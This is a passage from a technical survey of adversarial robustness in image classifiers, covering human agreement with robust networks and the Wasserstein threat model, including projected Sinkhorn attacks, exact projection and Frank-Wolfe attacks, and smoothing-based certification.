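Addepalli and colleagues trained a large network that was about as accurate on unaltered images as one trained with a leading method of the time (85.32% against 85.36%). Their network was more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 (58.04% against 56.17%). At 16/255 they used trial-and-error attacks, because these mostly leave the true label intact, and their network was again more accurate (35.31% against 30.87%).

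Separating the two kinds of change therefore seems to help, but the experiment doesn't show that the network agrees with people more often, because it used LPIPS and the network's own answers instead of human labels throughout. Bartoldson and colleagues later found label changes at 8/255 when attacking a stronger network, which also casts doubt on the assumption that everything up to 12/255 is safe.

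Standard scores also cannot distinguish better resistance to harmless changes from a greater failure to respond to changes that alter the correct label. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both special treatments in a test on a smaller network, accuracy on untouched images fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, but accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%. Either effect could explain the rise, because both raise accuracy measured against the original labels.

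The method still needs a measure of similarity, because it keeps the ℓ∞ ball as an outer limit and relies on LPIPS to identify which changes inside it are harmless. The standard version of LPIPS couldn't distinguish the two kinds of attack, so the researchers computed it with an adversarially trained network instead. They also observed that attacks tend to change the apparent class of low-contrast images at budgets that leave high-contrast images recognisable, which is another reason to doubt that one ε suits a whole test set.

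### Do robust models see as people do?

A network could avoid both kinds of error if adversarial training happened to teach it the category boundaries that people use, despite the imperfect ball. To test this, Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and searched an image generator's output for pictures that two networks confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. The search gave 1,008 pictures, covering every pairing of the four networks and eight classes.

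Sixty participants chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture. The four networks matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other nine people who judged the same picture matched those answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or on answers that participants had marked as certain.

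By design, every answer had to match one network of each pair, so the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. People could still have sided with one network more than the others, but they didn't. In simulations that used one network's predictions to generate the answers, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, so a network with human-like boundaries could have stood out.

Seventeen other networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are a fairer guide to robust networks in general. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between these networks' robustness and their agreement with people, although 17 networks is a small sample for detecting one.

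The pictures didn't have to lie within 4/255 of any photograph, so these errors don't break the guarantee that adversarial training aims for. They show that a network's success inside the balls is weak evidence of where its boundaries lie elsewhere. The study doesn't show whether another distance would do better, because all 21 networks were built for the same ℓ∞ threat model. It also doesn't show that adversarial training makes agreement with people worse, because it included no ordinary networks for comparison.

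Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with the set that people would. They sampled a network's set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was more than 90% confident of the class. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each independent direction, their main measure is

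(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust networks it was about 250, and for real photographs of one class about 10. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension.

The researchers argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples. In a simplified model, where each class is an ellipsoid at a random place, every direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. A class that extends in nearly every direction is therefore close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Nearly all the samples from the networks' classes looked like noise, but some from the lowest-dimensional classes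 of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

The human side of this comparison is weaker, because Salvatore and colleagues used photographs from the dataset instead of collecting human judgements. People also recognise drawings, tilted pictures and photographs with noise on them, so their real sets are larger. The samples for the networks began as noise, which may make them more varied than photographs. The 90% threshold is also well above the 60–70% confidence that robust networks typically have in CIFAR-10 images they label correctly, so it may shrink the networks' sets for reasons unrelated to human perception. The gap between 250 and 10 is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. But the correlation doesn't show that ℓ∞ causes the gap, or that training with a different distance would close it.

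There is also good evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people. The changes that Gaziv and colleagues computed on robust networks could make people see a chosen animal, which would be unlikely if people and networks had nothing in common. To be misled equally often, people typically needed changes about twice as large as a separately trained robust network did. The gap between people and ordinary networks was far wider. Reznik and colleagues cite later work in which images optimised on robust networks also influenced activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, including a 2026 study that found stronger effects with robust networks than with ordinary ones. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that the two networks classified differently.

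These findings are compatible with Reznik and colleagues' results. Gaziv and colleagues tested whether people would follow a change to an image that a robust network had selected. This requires the network and people to share some sensitivities, but they can still disagree about many other images. Reznik and colleagues searched for those disagreements.

The distance used in training seems to affect how closely a network matches human perception. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 steered people's answers more efficiently than those trained with a budget of 1 or 10, and that networks trained with ℓ∞ were significantly less effective at this than those trained with ℓ2. They tested only one type of network, ResNet-50, and focused on ℓ2. It is unknown whether ℓ2 training would also improve agreement on Reznik and colleagues' pictures.

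## What does Wasserstein distance measure between two images, and how is it used in an attack?

The ℓp distances don't measure how far the content of a picture has moved. Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does, because it increases with how far brightness must move to turn one image into the other. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses it to define a threat model in which the attacker may make any change that keeps the image within a set Wasserstein distance of the original.

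### The definition

Think of a picture as a heap of brightness. Dividing every pixel value by the sum of all the values gives each pixel a share of the heap, and the shares add up to 1. Let x and y be two pictures in this form, with n values each. The distance between them depends on two tables:

- The transport plan P has n rows and n columns. Its entry P_ij is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i of x to pixel j of y. The entries on the diagonal are the brightness that stays put.
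- The cost matrix C has the same size. Its entry C_ij is the cost of moving one unit of brightness from pixel i to pixel j. Wong and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the two pixels, so a move to the next pixel costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and staying put costs nothing.

The cost of a plan is the sum of every P_ij multiplied by its C_ij, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

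d(x, y) = min Σ P_ij C_ij, over all P with no negative entries,

subject to Σ_j P_ij = x_i for every i, and Σ_i P_ij = y_j for every j.

The first condition requires the brightness sent from each pixel, including any that stays there, to add up to that pixel's brightness in x. The second requires the brightness arriving at each pixel to add up to its brightness in y. In colour images, brightness moves only within its own channel, so red cannot become blue.

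The cost matrix can be defined in different ways. With plain distances, moving half the brightness by two pixels costs the same as moving all of it by one. Squaring the distances penalizes long moves more, so the two-pixel move would cost twice as much as the one-pixel move. Wong and colleagues tried powers from 1 to 5 and found that higher ones made the altered pictures look blockier, but they used plain distances in their main experiments.

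Moving brightness around an image doesn't change the total, so Wasserstein distance makes sense only for images with the same total brightness. Dividing each image by its own total makes the totals equal, but it also puts a dimmed copy at distance zero from the original. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) therefore require the attacker to preserve the total brightness.

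### Shifting a picture and greying it

Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference between Wasserstein distance and ℓ∞ distance with a picture of six pixels. A numerical version starts with a row of three white pixels followed by three black ones: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Making every pixel greyer by 0.4 gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4. Both changes keep the total pixel value at 3.

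In the shift, three white pixels each hold a third of the brightness and move by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 3 × ⅓ × 1 = 1. In the greying, 40% of the brightness moves out of the left half of the row by three pixels, half the picture's width, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Greying by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.2 |

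The shift is as large as any change can be under ℓ∞, yet it is the smaller of the two under Wasserstein distance.

This reversal depends on the amount of greying. Greying this row by t gives a Wasserstein distance of 3t, so when t is below a third, greying is the smaller change under both distances. Picture size also matters, because brightness has to move further in a larger picture. If the left half of a picture is white and the right half black, greying it by 8/255 gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.5 when the picture is 32 pixels wide and about 3.5 when it is 224. A faint loss of contrast across a large photograph can therefore produce a larger Wasserstein distance than moving the whole photograph by three pixels.

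Shifting a whole picture by s pixels gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly s, whatever the picture shows, as long as nothing leaves the frame. The distance is at most s because moving all the brightness by s is one possible plan. It is at least s because the distance between the two pictures' centres of brightness is a lower bound, as Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) proved in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*. For the 32×32 picture of black and white stripes, a one-pixel shift gave the largest possible ℓ2 distance, but the Wasserstein distance is 1. Moving all the brightness from one corner of a picture that size to the opposite corner would give a Wasserstein distance of about 44.

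Hu and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by 5%, 10% and 20% of their width and found average Wasserstein distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7, roughly in proportion to the shift. The ℓ2 distance only doubled between the smallest shift and the largest.

### What a budget of 0.1 allows

Wong and colleagues often used a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which they describe as moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel. The attacker could also move 5% of it by two pixels. Shifting the whole image by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, ten times this budget. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore excludes such shifts, even though small shifts are far closer under Wasserstein distance than under ℓp distances.

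The Wasserstein ball includes sharp local changes. In an evenly grey 32×32 picture, each pixel holds about 0.1% of the total brightness. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can empty about 100 of the 1,024 pixels into their neighbours, leaving black pixels next to pixels twice as bright as before. An attacker who knows which pixels the classifier relies on can use the whole budget there.

### Earlier uses on images

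Researchers compared pictures this way long before anyone used the distance to attack classifiers. In *A Unified Approach to the Change of Resolution*, Peleg, Werman and Rom (1989) treated a greyscale picture as a collection of black and white pebbles, with the same number at every pixel and more white ones where the picture is brighter. The distance between two pictures is the least total movement needed to rearrange the pebbles of one into the other.

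Peleg and colleagues gave an example of three 3×3-pixel pictures, each showing a white bar through the centre. The second bar is at 45° to the first, and the third is at 90°. Any two of the pictures differ in exactly four pixels, so any given ℓp distance is the same for all three pairs. The pebble distance is 4 between the first and second pictures but 4√2, or about 5.7, between the first and third, which they considered closer to intuition. They used the measure to reduce a picture's size or number of grey levels while keeping the result as close as possible to the original, and noted that it took a great deal of computation.

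The mathematical problem behind the "earth mover's distance" goes back to Gaspard Monge in 1781. Rubner and colleagues popularised the name, which treats one picture as earth and the other as holes to fill. They mostly moved the earth through a space of colours, so the distance depended on how different two colours were, not on how far apart two pixels were. They also reduced each picture to a few dominant colours, about nine on average in a collection of 20,000 photographs, which kept the transport plans small.

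A distance based on colour alone can't distinguish a blue sky above a green field from a blue lake below green treetops, so Rubner and colleagues also tried a version that included position. Their success in finding similar photographs is therefore only indirect evidence for the pixel-based distance that Wong and colleagues used.

### Why projection is hard

Wong and colleagues kept projected gradient descent as their attack but replaced the usual ball with a Wasserstein ball, which makes the projection much harder. Clipping each pixel value separately projects an image onto an ℓ∞ ball but not onto a Wasserstein ball, because how much one pixel may change depends on where the brightness comes from and how much of the budget the other pixels use.

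Let x be the original picture, w the picture after the latest step, and z its projection. The attacker has to solve

minimise ½ Σ (w_j − z_j)² over z and P,

subject to Σ_j P_ij = x_i, Σ_i P_ij = z_j and Σ P_ij C_ij ≤ ε.

The solution is the picture z closest to w in ℓ2 distance, together with a plan that turns x into z within the budget. The ℓ2 distance only selects a point in the ball and doesn't affect which pictures the ball contains.

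The size of the plan P makes the projection difficult to compute. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a full plan has about 9.4 million entries. For an ImageNet picture, it has about 22.7 billion. The attack on CIFAR-10 took up to 400 steps per picture, with a projection at each one, so a general-purpose solver would be far too slow.

### How an entropy term helps

*Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) had already addressed the simpler problem of computing the distance between two given images. For histograms with n entries and a general cost matrix, exact methods take time that grows at least as fast as n³ log n, and comparing two histograms with a few hundred entries could take more than a few seconds.

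The cheapest plan can always be a sparse one, with at most 2n − 1 of its n² entries above zero. Cuturi instead favoured plans that spread brightness over many routes. The entropy of a plan, −Σ P_ij log P_ij, is higher the more evenly the plan spreads brightness, and Cuturi minimised

Σ P_ij C_ij − (1/λ) × entropy.

The larger λ is, the less the entropy matters and the closer the answer is to the exact distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, a 2025 text, says that the entropy term makes the problem smooth and strictly convex and lets it scale to larger inputs. Strict convexity means there is only one best plan.

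That plan has the form P_ij = u_i × exp(−λC_ij) × v_j, so the n² unknown entries reduce to 2n scaling factors. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these factors by starting from the table exp(−λC_ij), rescaling its rows to the required totals, then its columns, and repeating.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels hold 0.8 and 0.2 of the brightness and should end up with 0.5 each. The exact plan moves 0.3 from the first to the second, giving a total transport distance of 0.3. If exp(−λ) is 0.1, the starting table has 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Each round scales the rows to 0.8 and 0.2 and then the columns to 0.5 and 0.5, which disturbs the rows again, but less each time. The first row adds up to 0.63 after one round, 0.74 after two and 0.78 after three. The process settles on a plan that moves 0.303 from the first pixel to the second and 0.003 back, giving a total of 0.306. The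 entropy term causes the unnecessary movement back.

On MNIST digits, Cuturi found that the approximate distance stayed about 10% above the exact one even for large λ. The entropy term can also be interpreted in terms of mutual information, because in a plan with higher entropy, knowing where a unit of brightness started gives less information about where it ends up. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet later proved in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) that the method approximates the exact distance in time nearly proportional to n², the number of entries in the cost matrix.

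### Three corrections, repeated

Wong and colleagues added the same kind of term to the projection problem:

minimise ½ Σ (w_j − z_j)² + (1/λ) Σ P_ij log P_ij,

under the same three conditions as before. A standard technique gives each condition its own multiplier, or dual variable, which acts as a price for violating it. Here α has one value for each pixel of the original picture (it is unrelated to the attack's step size), β has one value for each pixel of the projected picture, and ψ is a single number for the budget. At the solution,

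P_ij = exp(α_i) × exp(−ψC_ij − 1) × exp(β_j), and z_j = w_j − β_j/λ.

A CIFAR-10 picture now involves 6,145 unknowns instead of more than nine million. The algorithm, which Wong and colleagues named projected Sinkhorn iteration, updates one dual variable at a time while holding the other two fixed:

1. The α update corrects the rows of the plan. It sets α_i = log x_i − log Σ_j exp(−ψC_ij − 1) exp(β_j), after which the brightness leaving each pixel matches the original picture.
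2. The β update corrects the columns, so that the brightness arriving at each pixel matches z. In Cuturi's problem the target picture is given, but here z is itself unknown and changes with β. Solving for β_j therefore takes a special function, the Lambert W function, which is the inverse of t × exp(t).
3. The ψ update corrects the transport cost. ψ acts as a price on distance. If the current plan costs more than ε, the update raises ψ, which shrinks the entries for long moves. If the plan costs less, the update lowers ψ, though never below zero.

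When the values stop changing, the algorithm returns z, a picture within the budget. Because of the entropy term, z isn't exactly the point in the ball closest to w. Too much entropy also blurs the picture. With λ at 1 or 10, the blurring was so severe that Wong and colleagues found no adversarial examples, and they settled on 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) later showed that the approximation can land well inside the ball, which weakens the attack. They also developed an exact projection.

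### Moving brightness only to nearby pixels

Each round of these updates still processes the whole n × n table. Wong and colleagues reduced this work by letting brightness move only within a small k×k square centred on its starting pixel. Each pixel then has at most k² destinations, so the work per round falls from order n² to order nk². For k = 5, the CIFAR-10 table shrinks from 9.4 million entries to 76,800, and the ImageNet table from 22.7 billion to 3.8 million. Wu and colleagues note that the full ImageNet table would not fit in the memory of most graphics processors.

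On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 squares, projecting a batch of 100 images typically took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each. At less than a second per batch, the projection is fast enough to repeat throughout an attack and during adversarial training.

Every picture the shortcut produces is still inside the full Wasserstein ball, because a local plan is a valid transport plan, but the attack can no longer reach every picture in that ball. Hu and colleagues point out that a 5×5 square limits shifts to two pixels in any direction. Repeating the attack step doesn't extend this limit, because every projection measures movement from the original picture. So even with an unlimited budget, the attack cannot reproduce the three-pixel shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used to fool classifiers.

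This limit seems to matter little for the budgets that Wong and colleagues tested. Attacks with 5×5 and larger squares performed about equally well, but 3×3 squares were too restrictive against a robust MNIST network.

### Wasserstein distance between whole datasets

A separate line of research trains classifiers against a "Wasserstein ball" around the whole distribution of data instead of a single picture. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses this approach, known as distributionally robust optimisation. Each training picture holds a share of the total probability, and the transport plan moves these shares, instead of brightness, from the original pictures to altered ones. Each move is typically measured by the squared ℓp distance between the two pictures, and the average over the whole dataset must stay within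 a set limit.

Finding the worst distribution within an arbitrary fixed budget is intractable for complex networks, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the budget with a penalty. For each training picture z₀, they search for the altered picture z that maximises

loss(z) − γ × cost(z, z₀),

where γ sets the price of a change. If the loss is smooth enough and γ large enough, this search is easy to solve, and it gives a bound on the average loss over every distribution within a certain distance of the data.

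When the limit applies to the average change across pictures, an attacker can change some pictures more than others. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, measure the change to each picture with ℓ∞ and limit the root mean square of these changes to 8/255. An attacker who leaves three quarters of the pictures untouched can then change the rest by 16/255 each. Their attack leaves pictures that the classifier already gets wrong unchanged, so it can change the others more. If the limit applies to the largest change instead of an average, the method reduces to the usual threat model, with a separate ball around every picture.

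Neither version accounts for where the pixels are. Both keep an ℓp distance between two pictures, so shifting the striped picture by one pixel still counts as the largest possible change.

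## How well has the Wasserstein threat model held up?

Wong and colleagues' first results on CIFAR-10 suggested that Wasserstein attacks were powerful but that training could stop most of them. With a radius of 0.1, enough to move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, their attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A network trained against the attack kept 76% accuracy under attack. Another network, certified against ℓ∞ changes, fell only from 66% to 61%, although it had not been trained on Wasserstein attacks.

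In 2020 two research groups showed that the attack was much weaker than it could have been. Ordinary networks were even more fragile than the 3% suggested, and the defended network was far less robust than it had seemed. The 61% also comes from the original attack, so it may be too high.

### Gaps in the definition

Under Wong and colleagues' definition, a dimmed copy of a picture is at distance zero from the original. Hu and colleagues exploited this by dividing every pixel value in the MNIST test digits by 30, and the defended MNIST network mislabelled 86% of the dimmed digits. A white stroke at level 255 drops to about 8, so people might struggle to read these digits too. Wong and colleagues' attack never dimmed pictures this way, because it rescaled each altered picture so that its pixel values added up to the original total.

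The original attack had a problem with clipping. Moving brightness into a pixel can push its value above white, and attackers usually clip such values back to the valid range. This is harmless under an ℓp distance, because clipping only brings a value closer to the original. Under Wasserstein distance, clipping changes the picture's total brightness and can put it over the attack's distance budget. Hu and colleagues found that the original attack often used less than half its budget, so clipping rarely took it over. With their stronger attack, clipping left pictures 50% over budget on average, and some were more than 200% over.

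Their repaired definition allows an altered picture only if it meets three conditions:

- Its Wasserstein distance from the original is at most ε.
- Its total brightness is the same as the original's.
- Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

To enforce the last condition, they added another set of dual variables to the projection, one for each pixel, which penalize values above white. This raised the time for an attack on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the previous step's dual variables brought it back to 38 minutes.

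### Stronger attacks on the same networks

Hu and colleagues also changed the step the attack takes before each projection. The original attack used only the sign of the gradient, so it shifted every pixel value by the same small amount. The new attack takes much larger steps and changes the most influential pixels the most. The table gives the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network.

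| Scaled radius | Original attack | Larger steps | Larger steps, scaled to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 80% | 68% |
| 50 | 82% | 70% | 35% |
| 100 | 82% | 55% | 20% |
| 200 | 81% | 23% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues multiplied each radius by the number of pixels, but didn't specify whether they counted 1,024 positions or 3,072 colour values. A scaled radius of 100 is therefore either about 0.1 or about 0.03 on the original scale. A sample log on their code page, *improved_wasserstein* (Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020), suggests the smaller figure. Accuracy in the log is 59.8% at a radius of 0.005, which is a scaled radius of 15 with 3,072 values or 5 with 1,024. In the full results, accuracy was 76% at 5, 68% at 10 and 58% at 20, so 15 fits better. The log doesn't include the network's name, so this is only a hint. Neither conversion reproduces the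 76% that Wong and colleagues reported at 0.1, so the network or the settings probably differed too.

Wu and colleagues explained why the original attack needed large steps. They took two random 20×20 pictures at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The result should have been at a distance of 0.5, but the original method put it between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the picture was already inside the ball and shouldn't have moved, but the method still pulled it in to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555. In an attack, every projection therefore pulls the picture back towards the original, so small steps make almost no progress. Weakening the entropy term reduces the error, but eventually causes numerical failures.

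Their solution was to search over transport plans instead of pictures. A plan P determines the altered picture, because the brightness arriving at each pixel is a column total. The attacker looks for the plan that most increases the classifier's error, provided that each row i adds up to the original brightness x_i and the total cost is at most δ, the radius multiplied by the picture's total brightness. If G is the plan after a gradient step, the projection is

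minimise ½ Σ (P_ij − G_ij)², over all P with no negative entries,

subject to Σ_j P_ij = x_i and Σ P_ij C_ij ≤ δ.

The algorithm solves this by searching for a single number λ, the price of movement:

1. Subtract λC_ij from every entry of G, which penalises long moves most.
2. Shift all the entries in each row by the same amount and set negative ones to zero, choosing the shift so that the row adds up to x_i.
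3. If the resulting plan costs more than δ, raise λ. If it costs less, lower λ.

Each round halves the range in which λ can lie, and 15 rounds are usually enough.

Wu and colleagues' other attack, based on the Frank-Wolfe method, needs no projection. At each step it treats the classifier's error as a linear function of the transport plan, finds the permitted plan that would increase the error most, and moves part of the way towards it. The attack never exceeds the transport budget, because an average of two permitted plans is also permitted. Finding the best plan still requires a small entropy term, but each round is two to three times faster than a round of the exact projection. Both attacks can push pixels above white, so the researchers corrected the finished pictures with a further projection that respects the valid range.

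The next table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each attack. The results for the approximate projection come from the strongest setting that ran without numerical failure.

| Test set | Radius | Approximate projection | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
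| ImageNet (100 images) | 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

At a radius of 0.005, the exact attack lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy about as much as Wong and colleagues reported at 0.1, a radius twenty times as large. In an evenly grey 32×32 image, a radius of 0.005 allows the brightness of about five pixels to move by one position each.

The defended networks also lost much of their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81.7% on untouched images to 42.2% under the exact attack at 0.005. On MNIST, it fell from 97.3% to 1.1% at 0.1, whereas an undefended network was 63.4% accurate under the same attack. Training against the weak attack had apparently made the MNIST network more vulnerable to a strong one.

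Adversarial training helps when the training attack is strong. Wu and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe attack to train a CIFAR-10 network that kept 56.8% accuracy against the best of their attacks at a budget of 0.005. Hu and colleagues also retrained their networks, but their CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because accuracy under attack was 43% at scaled radii of both 200 and 1,600. The larger ball contains every image in the smaller one and many more, so the unchanged accuracy may mean that the attack failed to use the extra room. Wu and colleagues found a clearer case of attack failure on the defended MNIST network, where accuracy under their Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.5, because the final correction for the pixel range undid much of the attack.

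The exact attacks also undermined one apparent link between Wasserstein distance and perception. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, which might suggest that the distance respects image structure. Wu and colleagues traced this to the entropy term, which makes every pixel spread its brightness evenly among its neighbours. In flat regions these movements cancel out, but at an edge brightness flows from the light side to the dark side, so the change traces the outline. With little or no entropy, the perturbations affect only a few pixels, but the outlines came back when Wu and colleagues raised the entropy in their own attack.

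### Why guarantees are difficult

Each improved attack lowered the earlier estimates of robustness, so a proof would be especially useful. The interval method that verifiers use for ℓ∞, with a separate range for every pixel, is almost useless in a Wasserstein ball. In a uniform mid-grey picture of 32×32 pixels, moving all of one pixel's brightness to its neighbour changes the picture by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001, and so does taking enough from a neighbour to turn the pixel white. A ball with any larger radius lets each pixel take every value from black to white. The attacker can change only a few pixels this much at once, but separate ranges don't capture that limit. The verifier would have to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every possible picture, which is false for any useful classifier.

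*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) obtained the first guarantee designed for this threat model by describing a change to an image as a flow, which specifies how much brightness crosses the boundary between each pair of neighbouring pixels. Brightness that travels further counts once at each boundary it crosses. If brightness can move only horizontally or vertically, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of the absolute flows.

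When a row of three white and three black pixels shifts one place to the right, a third of the brightness flows across each of three pixel boundaries, and these flows add up to 1, which is the Wasserstein distance. Describing a 32×32 picture this way takes 1,984 flows, instead of a transport plan with about a million entries per colour channel.

Since the distance between pictures is now an ℓ1 distance between flows, Levine and Feizi could use an existing kind of guarantee for ℓ1, called randomised smoothing. Their classifier makes thousands of noisy copies of a picture by moving random amounts of brightness between neighbouring pixels, labels each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture can alter the vote only slightly. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change within the radius

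ρ = (σ/4) × ln(p / (1 − p))

can make another label win, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This version of the formula allows for straight-line movement, as in Wong and colleagues' attack. With σ = 0.01 and 99% of the votes, the radius is about 0.0115. The network can only estimate p from a finite sample, so the guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

Adding noise directly to the pixels also gives a guarantee, because the ℓ1 distance between two pictures is at most twice their Wasserstein distance. But noise in the flows damages the picture less. Moving brightness between pixels inside a k×k square doesn't change the square's total brightness, so only flows across its edge affect that total. The variance of the total is 4kσ², compared with k²σ² for pixel noise, which for a 10×10 square is 40σ² instead of 100σ².

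The certified radii are nevertheless small:

- On MNIST, the best median radius was 0.0132, with 98.0% accuracy on untouched digits. Pixel noise reached 0.0062.
- On CIFAR-10, it was 0.000223, with 77.6% accuracy on untouched images.

The median here means that at least half of all test images are classified correctly and have a guarantee out to that radius. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee covers moving less than one pixel's brightness by one position. The radius of 0.1 that Wong and colleagues used is about 450 times larger than the guaranteed radius.

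Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier withstood the original attack at radii about a hundred times larger than the certified ones. They called for tighter guarantees and better attacks, and the better attacks came first. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, later adapted smoothing to heartbeat recordings. These recordings are one-dimensional, so the Wasserstein distance between two of them has a simple formula that doesn't require approximating a transport plan. Smoothing recovered some of the accuracy lost to their attack, but the gain was often limited.

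### Protection against ordinary distortions

ℓp distances handle shifts, rotations and blurs poorly, which was one reason to look beyond them. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether training against Wasserstein attacks protects a network from these distortions. They applied each distortion at a fixed strength instead of searching for the most damaging version. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results.

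| Distortion | Average Wasserstein distance | Ordinary network | Network trained against Wasserstein attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 2.0 | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.8 | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation by 20° | 2.8 | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur over 3 pixels | 0.8 | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur over 7 pixels | 2.2 | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Hu and colleagues counted blur as the only success, though the trained network also did better on the largest rotation. On MNIST it did worse than an ordinary network on every distortion except the largest shift, where it was one percentage point better.

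They suggested that the trained networks didn't withstand large enough radii. That must be part of the explanation, since even the 5° rotation has a distance of 0.8. But distance alone can't explain the pattern. The 5° rotation and the narrowest blur are equally far from the original on average, yet training raised accuracy by 34 percentage points on the blur and lowered it by 9 on the rotation. This is probably because Hu and colleagues' attack kept the entropy term, which spreads brightness among neighbouring pixels much as a blur does, so the network may have learned to cope with blurring in particular.

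The Wasserstein ball also contains far more than natural distortions. In a shift, all the brightness moves in the same direction, but an attacker can send neighbouring pixels in opposite directions for the same price. Hu and colleagues considered limiting how much the movements may differ:

Σ P_ij |j − i|² − |Σ P_ij (j − i)|²,

where i and j stand for pixel positions and the entries of P add up to 1. This quantity is zero when all the brightness moves by the same amount in the same direction, and grows as the movements diverge. The limit would favour shifts over scattered changes, but the permitted plans no longer form a convex set, which makes the projection much harder. In another version of their paper, *Improved Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020) warned practitioners that Wasserstein-robust networks could give them a false sense of security.

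### Which perceptual failures does transport fix?

For ranking pictures by similarity, Wasserstein distance handles small shifts better than ℓp distances do. A robustness test needs more than a good ranking, because every image within the budget has to be acceptable. The budget must be at least 1 to include a one-pixel shift, which is 200 times the radius at which exact attacks defeat nearly every CIFAR-10 image. With that budget, an attacker could also move every pixel's brightness one position in whatever direction does the most harm. Larger shifts need an even bigger budget, although people recognise the content just as easily.

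Brightness remains a problem. The repaired definition stops an attacker from dimming a picture at zero distance, but only by forbidding any change in total brightness, so even a dimming too slight to notice falls outside the ball.

A similar gap remains for colour, because Hu and colleagues' formula divides each of the red, green and blue channels by its own total, while their repaired definition fixes only the combined total. Read literally, the definition lets an attacker halve the red in an evenly grey picture and raise the green and blue by a quarter each. The result is visibly blue-green, yet its Wasserstein distance from the original is zero. Requiring each channel to keep its own total would close the gap, and the attacks already meet this requirement in practice because they move brightness only within a channel. But the requirement would also exclude every slight change of tint,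 much as the brightness rule excludes slight dimming.

Small movements that change a picture's meaning are the hardest case for Wasserstein distance, because it measures only how much brightness moves and how far. Moving 5% of a digit's ink by four pixels gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.2. If that ink closes the gap at the lower left of a 5, the digit could become a 6. Shifting the whole 5 by one pixel leaves it a 5 but gives a distance of 1. The 6 would then be five times closer to the original than the shifted 5 is. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between distance and label with ℓp distances.

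### Moving patches or features instead of pixels

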